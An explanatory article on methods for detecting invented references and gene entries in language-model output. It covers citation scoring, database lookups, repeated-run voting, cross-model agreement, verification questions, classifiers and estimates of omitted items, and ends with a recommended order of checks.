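In one of CiteCheck's test references, the last digit of a preprint number had changed from 8 to 9. The new number probably belongs to a different paper, so a program that only checked whether the link worked would accept the reference.

Language models can make a similar mistake. CiteCheck's first comparison sometimes gave too much weight to a matching identifier even when the title was completely different. A second model therefore reviews cases in which an identifier or web search led to a real paper whose title differs from the one cited. Without this review, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.9%.

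The score that a program uses can hide such errors too. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models against the same three indexes. Each reference got a score out of 100:

score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

A score of 80 or more counted as a confirmed match, but a reference with the exact title and year of a real paper scores 80 even if its authors are entirely false. The formula also ignores the DOI. A safer rule would require each important field to match.

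For a gene list with identifiers, the program should fetch the record for each identifier and compare its symbol with the one in the list. A match only shows that the gene exists, so the program must also check that the gene is linked to the disorder. A real gene that causes a different disease still counts as an invented item. CiteCheck has the same limit, because it checks whether a cited paper exists and whether its details are correct, but not whether the paper supports the claim.

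### When a search finds nothing

A strict rule can reject many real works. Naser counted every reference below 80 as hallucinated, which gave an overall rate of 42%. But a model with web search then looked for 225 of the references and found that most of the near misses were real:

| Score | References checked | Found to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 75 | 75 |
| 65 to 79 | 75 | 71 |
| Below 65 | 75 | 8 |

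If references scoring 65 or more count as real, the overall rate falls from 42% to 17%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model under the strict rule, it falls from 56.8% to 22.8%. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, although they rely on another model's searches. The looser rule counts some references with wrong details as real, so these figures measure how often a model invents a work, not how often it cites a real one badly.

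Lookups can also miss real papers because of gaps in coverage. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, looked up 1,131 versions of 997 real papers through Zotero, a reference manager that can fetch a paper's details from its publisher. They got a valid record for 84.4% of the versions overall but only 49.4% in medicine, largely because journals' paywalls blocked Zotero. A program that treated every failed lookup as an invention would have rejected about half of the medical versions. PubMed covers medicine much better, so the choice of database matters as much as the matching rule.

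In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) used a program that accepted only perfect matches to check references in papers from four computing conferences. It typically left five to ten references per paper for a person to check. Many of these were real, such as earlier versions of preprints whose titles or authors had since changed. After the manual checks, 38 references had titles that did not exist at the cited location, all in papers from 2025 and none in those from 2021. Some were rewordings of real titles.

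Finding a title online doesn't prove that the work is real. Bienz and colleagues traced one false reference to an upload on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers without review. The document had empty figures and used bulleted lists instead of paragraphs. It was uploaded on the day of the submission deadline for the paper that cited it. False references can also enter Google Scholar after a published paper cites them. It is therefore better to check the publisher's record or a curated index than to count search results.

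A program should report a failed lookup as "not found" and name the databases it searched. It should label an item "invented" only if it has more evidence, such as a journal issue in which the cited pages contain a different article.

Once a program has found the right record, it can also correct the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the details of 931 papers, with web search on. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. This rose to 78.3% when the models revised their entries against records from Zotero, and the revision rarely spoiled a correct field. Searching and revising in one step spoiled correct fields more often, so it helps to fetch the record first and edit afterwards.

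### Keeping the items that recur

If no database covers the subject, a program can send the model the same question several times and count how often each item appears. Items the model has learned well should appear often, while guesses may change from one run to the next.

Suppose 12 genes are linked to a disorder, and a user asks a model five times to list eight of them. The five lists contain 40 entries in all. Three correct genes appear in all five lists, two in four lists, one in three and one in a single list. The wrong entries are a gene from a better-known disorder, which appears in four lists, another gene that appears in two, and seven that appear once each. The program can then keep only the genes that appear in at least a set number of lists.

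| Lists required | Genes kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 7 | 44% | 58% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 86% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 42% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |

A single list contains 5.4 correct genes on average, for a precision of 68% and a recall of 45%. Keeping only genes that appear in at least three lists improves both, because it removes most of the one-off errors and restores correct genes that some lists left out. But only the highest threshold removes the wrong gene from the better-known disorder, and it also removes half of the correct genes kept at three lists. No threshold can restore the five correct genes that didn't appear in any list.

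Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, tested this method with 50 lists per question. A program grouped items with nearly identical spelling, counted the items in each group and kept the groups whose count was above a threshold chosen on separate questions. The table shows ChatGPT's results on 1,000 list questions from Qampari.

| Method | Items per list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
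|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| One list, with rare items deleted | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| New list from the recurring items | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% | 19.5% |

Most of the gain came from adding items that a single list had missed. Precision hardly changed, so more than three quarters of the items that recurred often enough to be kept were still wrong or missing from the reference answers. The 50 lists together contained about 40% of the correct answers, but the threshold discarded roughly half of those. This trade-off doesn't depend on the model being an old one.

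Fifty runs may be more than a program needs. Thirukovalluru and colleagues measured how evenly the entries were spread across the groups, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is each group's share of the entries. The results stopped improving after roughly 20 lists, at about the point where H levelled off. Semantic entropy, a measure introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to flag doubtful answers to single questions. It groups whole answers by meaning and is high when the model keeps changing its answer. For lists, counting items separately is more useful, because two lists can differ as a whole while sharing most of their genes.

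### Agreement between models

A program can also compare different models. Naser found that agreement was a strong sign that a reference was real.

| Where the title appeared | Share with a confirmed match |
|---|---|
| In one model's output | 16.5% |
| In two models' output | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' output | 95.6% |
| In one of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| In two or three runs of the same model | 88.9% |

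These figures may be too favourable. Some prompts gave the models a set of real papers to choose from, and models choosing from the same set would naturally agree on real titles. Naser doesn't say whether the comparison excludes those replies. The overall results suggest there were many such replies, because 42% of all references had no confirmed match, compared with 74% of references to recent work and 55% of those to older work when models had to recall papers from memory.

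Agreement between models also favours well-known items. The confirmed references from each model had a median of at least 359 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields. A well-known gene for a disorder will probably appear in several models' lists, while a gene from one recent case report may appear in only one. A program that keeps only shared items would discard the less well-known gene, even though a specialist might find it the most useful entry.

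Two models do not always provide independent evidence. More than half of the distinct titles given by GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano appeared in both models' answers, a Jaccard index of 0.54. Most other pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25. Related models may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes.

Counting how many answers agree helps to expose errors only if the errors vary from one answer to the next. The models in a comparison may all have been trained on the same popular but wrong claim, or may all tend to confuse a rare disorder with a common one. Repeating a question to one model can fail in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 gave a wrong number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, so a majority vote would also have been wrong.

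### Questions about one item at a time

A second question can expose an invention that the model would repeat if asked for the list again. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) compared asking directly whether a paper with a certain title existed with asking indirectly, by asking who wrote it.

For the indirect test, the researchers asked the model for the authors in three separate sessions, so that it could not copy its earlier answers. The same model then estimated the overlap between each pair of author lists, and the average was the score. If two lists were identical and the third shared no names with them, the score would be 33%.

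Researchers tested whether a model names the same authors each time it is asked who wrote a paper. They used 1,000 computer science titles from each model and labelled a title as real if a web search found the exact wording. Models often gave inconsistent authors for invented titles but the right authors for real ones. A model can easily answer yes when asked directly whether an invented title is real, but giving the same false authors three times is harder. The test can still flag a real but obscure paper if the model has learned the title but not the authors, and it can miss an invented one if the model names the same prominent researcher every time.

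For a gene list, the indirect question would be "Which disorders does this gene cause?" The direct question, "Does this gene cause this disorder?", repeats the model's earlier answer, so the model may simply agree. If none of three separate answers to the indirect question mentions the disorder, the entry is worth checking.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own lists. The model drafts a list, writes a question to check each entry, answers the questions separately and then revises the list. In their example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model correctly answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

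The team tested Llama 65B on 56 questions about people of a certain profession born in a certain city. The table scales the results to 100 questions.

| Method | Correct entries | Wrong entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 59 | 295 | 17% |
| Checks answered with the draft in view | 41 | 98 | 29% |
| Checks answered together, without the draft | 38 | 68 | 36% |
| Each check answered in its own prompt | 38 | 79 | 32% |

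Hiding the draft made the checks more effective, probably because the model could no longer repeat its own errors. The best version removed 227 wrong entries but also 21 correct ones. That is worthwhile for a user who wants a reliable list, but it left even more gaps in lists that were already very incomplete, since each question had about 600 correct answers.

The loss isn't inevitable, since separate checks raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46% on 418 other questions with several short answers. Revision can replace a wrong answer with the right one when the answer is a particular name or date, but finding a replacement is harder when the list is open-ended.

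Training can teach a model to do such checks itself. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), the model answers a verification question that has the same correct answer as the original question, then updates its first reply. A judge model assesses the update's correctness and consistency separately. This separation is necessary because a model can pass a consistency test by repeating a mistake. The synonym experiments by Chen and colleagues point to the same weakness in newer models, which rejected wrong words supplied by the researchers far more reliably than wrong words they had produced themselves.

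### Classifiers trained on known errors

Another approach is to train a small program on entries that people or databases have already labelled as correct or wrong. Naser trained one on 27 features of a reference's text, including the number of authors, the year and the length of the journal's name. Once trained, the program needs no database.

The usual measure for such a classifier is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong reference as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.876 on references from the models used to train it. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5.

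References labelled "hallucinated" had fewer authors than confirmed ones and included "et al." less often (5% compared with 22%). But every reference that scored below 80 received that label, and most of them were probably real. Incomplete author lists may also have lowered some of the scores. The classifier may therefore detect careless references as well as invented ones, so it is better suited to choosing which references to look up first than to deciding which to delete.

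Other classifiers use the model's internal activity instead of its text. Researchers record this activity at the end of an entry as a long list of numbers, h. From labelled examples, they fit a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b. A simple version then calculates the probability that a new entry is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A classifier that reads a model's internal activity could reveal doubt that the model doesn't express, since models have internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. But a familiar name can still be wrong, so a classifier that has learned to detect familiar genes would accept a famous gene attached to the wrong disorder. The classifier also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies with closed models don't usually give customers.

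If the same disorders appear in training and testing, either kind of classifier can score well by learning which disorders the model answers most accurately. A high score then gives little reason to trust the classifier on a disorder it hasn't seen. A fairer test holds back whole disorders from training, just as Naser held back whole models.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related method by Gottesman and Geva, which uses a model's internal activity to predict how much it knows about a subject before it writes anything. Such a prediction could help an app decide whether to search a database first, but it wouldn't identify the wrong entries in a list.

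### Finding what is missing

Reviewers rarely notice omissions, so the most direct way to find them is to subtract the model's list from a trusted database's list. If the database has 12 genes and the model gave seven of them, the subtraction returns the names of the other five. Both lists must use official gene symbols, or a synonym will look like an omission. A gene missing from both lists will go undetected, so combining two databases helps when they draw on different sources.

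Without a trusted list of genes for the disorder, a program can ask the model about each gene in a wider set of candidates. The size of that set matters a great deal. Suppose 12 genes are linked to the disorder, and the model accepts 90% of them but only 1% of other genes.

| Candidates | Correct genes accepted | Wrong genes accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 protein-coding genes | about 11 | about 200 | 5% |
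| 200 genes for related disorders | about 11 | about 2 | 85% |

The narrower set gives a far better list if it contains the right genes. A hospital's test panel for a group of related disorders would be a sensible source.

### Estimating how much a model has left out

Repeated runs can also show whether a model is likely to produce more correct items. If many correct items have appeared only once, further runs will probably produce new ones, but if every item has appeared many times, the model may produce few others. Botanists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species remain undiscovered.

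Li and colleagues turned this into a method for counting what a model knows. A program collects many replies, removes wrong items with the help of a database and merges different names for the same thing. It then counts how many items appeared once (n₁), twice (n₂) and so on. If the original number of runs grows by t times that number, the estimate of new correct items is:

U = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ

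hₛ = −(−t)ˢ × P(B ≥ s)

B is the number of successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1). This weighting reduces the influence of the later terms, which would otherwise make the estimate swing wildly. With k = 2 and as many new runs as old ones (t = 1), it becomes:

U = 0.75n₁ − 0.25n₂

In the example with five runs, one correct gene appeared once and none appeared twice, so five more runs should add about 0.75 new correct genes. Yet the database lists five correct genes that the model never named. Even an accurate estimate could miss these, because it predicts what the model would produce, not what is true of the disorder. If six correct genes had appeared once and two twice, the estimate would be 4, and more runs would be worthwhile.

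Li and colleagues tried the method on diseases, asking each model 3,000 times for a list of 50. They checked the names against an ontology of 11,872 diseases and estimated how many would appear in 300,000 further requests.

| Model | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 763 | 763 |
| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 213 | 686 |

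The estimated number of diseases known to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was more than four times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This gap more likely arose because Claude kept repeating the same common diseases when given the same open-ended prompt than because it knew fewer. The estimate measures only what a model can list in response to one prompt, and asking about particular diseases would probably show that it knows many more. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer requested lists raised the estimates, which supports this explanation.

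The researchers also extrapolated much further than they had tested. They hid part of their data and predicted how many new items it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part. They then used the method to predict how many new items 100 times as many requests would produce. For a gene list, the estimate is safer for a modest question, such as whether another five or ten runs would be worthwhile.

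### The order of checks for a gene list

Database checks should come before repeated runs and further questions to the model, because a curated record is better evidence than any amount of agreement. For a list of genes linked to one disorder, a reasonable order is:

1. Remove placeholders and duplicates, and convert the remaining names to official symbols.
2. Retrieve the genes that one or two curated databases link to the disorder. Mark each entry in the model's list as supported or not found.
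3. Add the genes that appear in the databases but not in the model's list, and record where they came from.
4. Search the literature for the entries marked as not found. If the model gave a reference, compare its title, authors and identifier with the real record, then read the paper to see whether it supports the link.
5. If too many entries remain for someone to read about, rank them by how often they recur across runs and models and by the answers to indirect questions.
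6. Put any entries that are still unresolved in a separate group labelled "unconfirmed".

For the diabetes list, the second step would support all four genes, and the third would add others that the model left out, such as INS and ABCC8. The program would not need to run the model again.

For a newly described disorder, the databases may have no entry. Steps 2 and 3 then return nothing, and the evidence has to come mainly from the literature search. Repeated runs can help decide which genes to read about first, but a gene that appears in every run still belongs in the unconfirmed group until someone finds a supporting paper or record.
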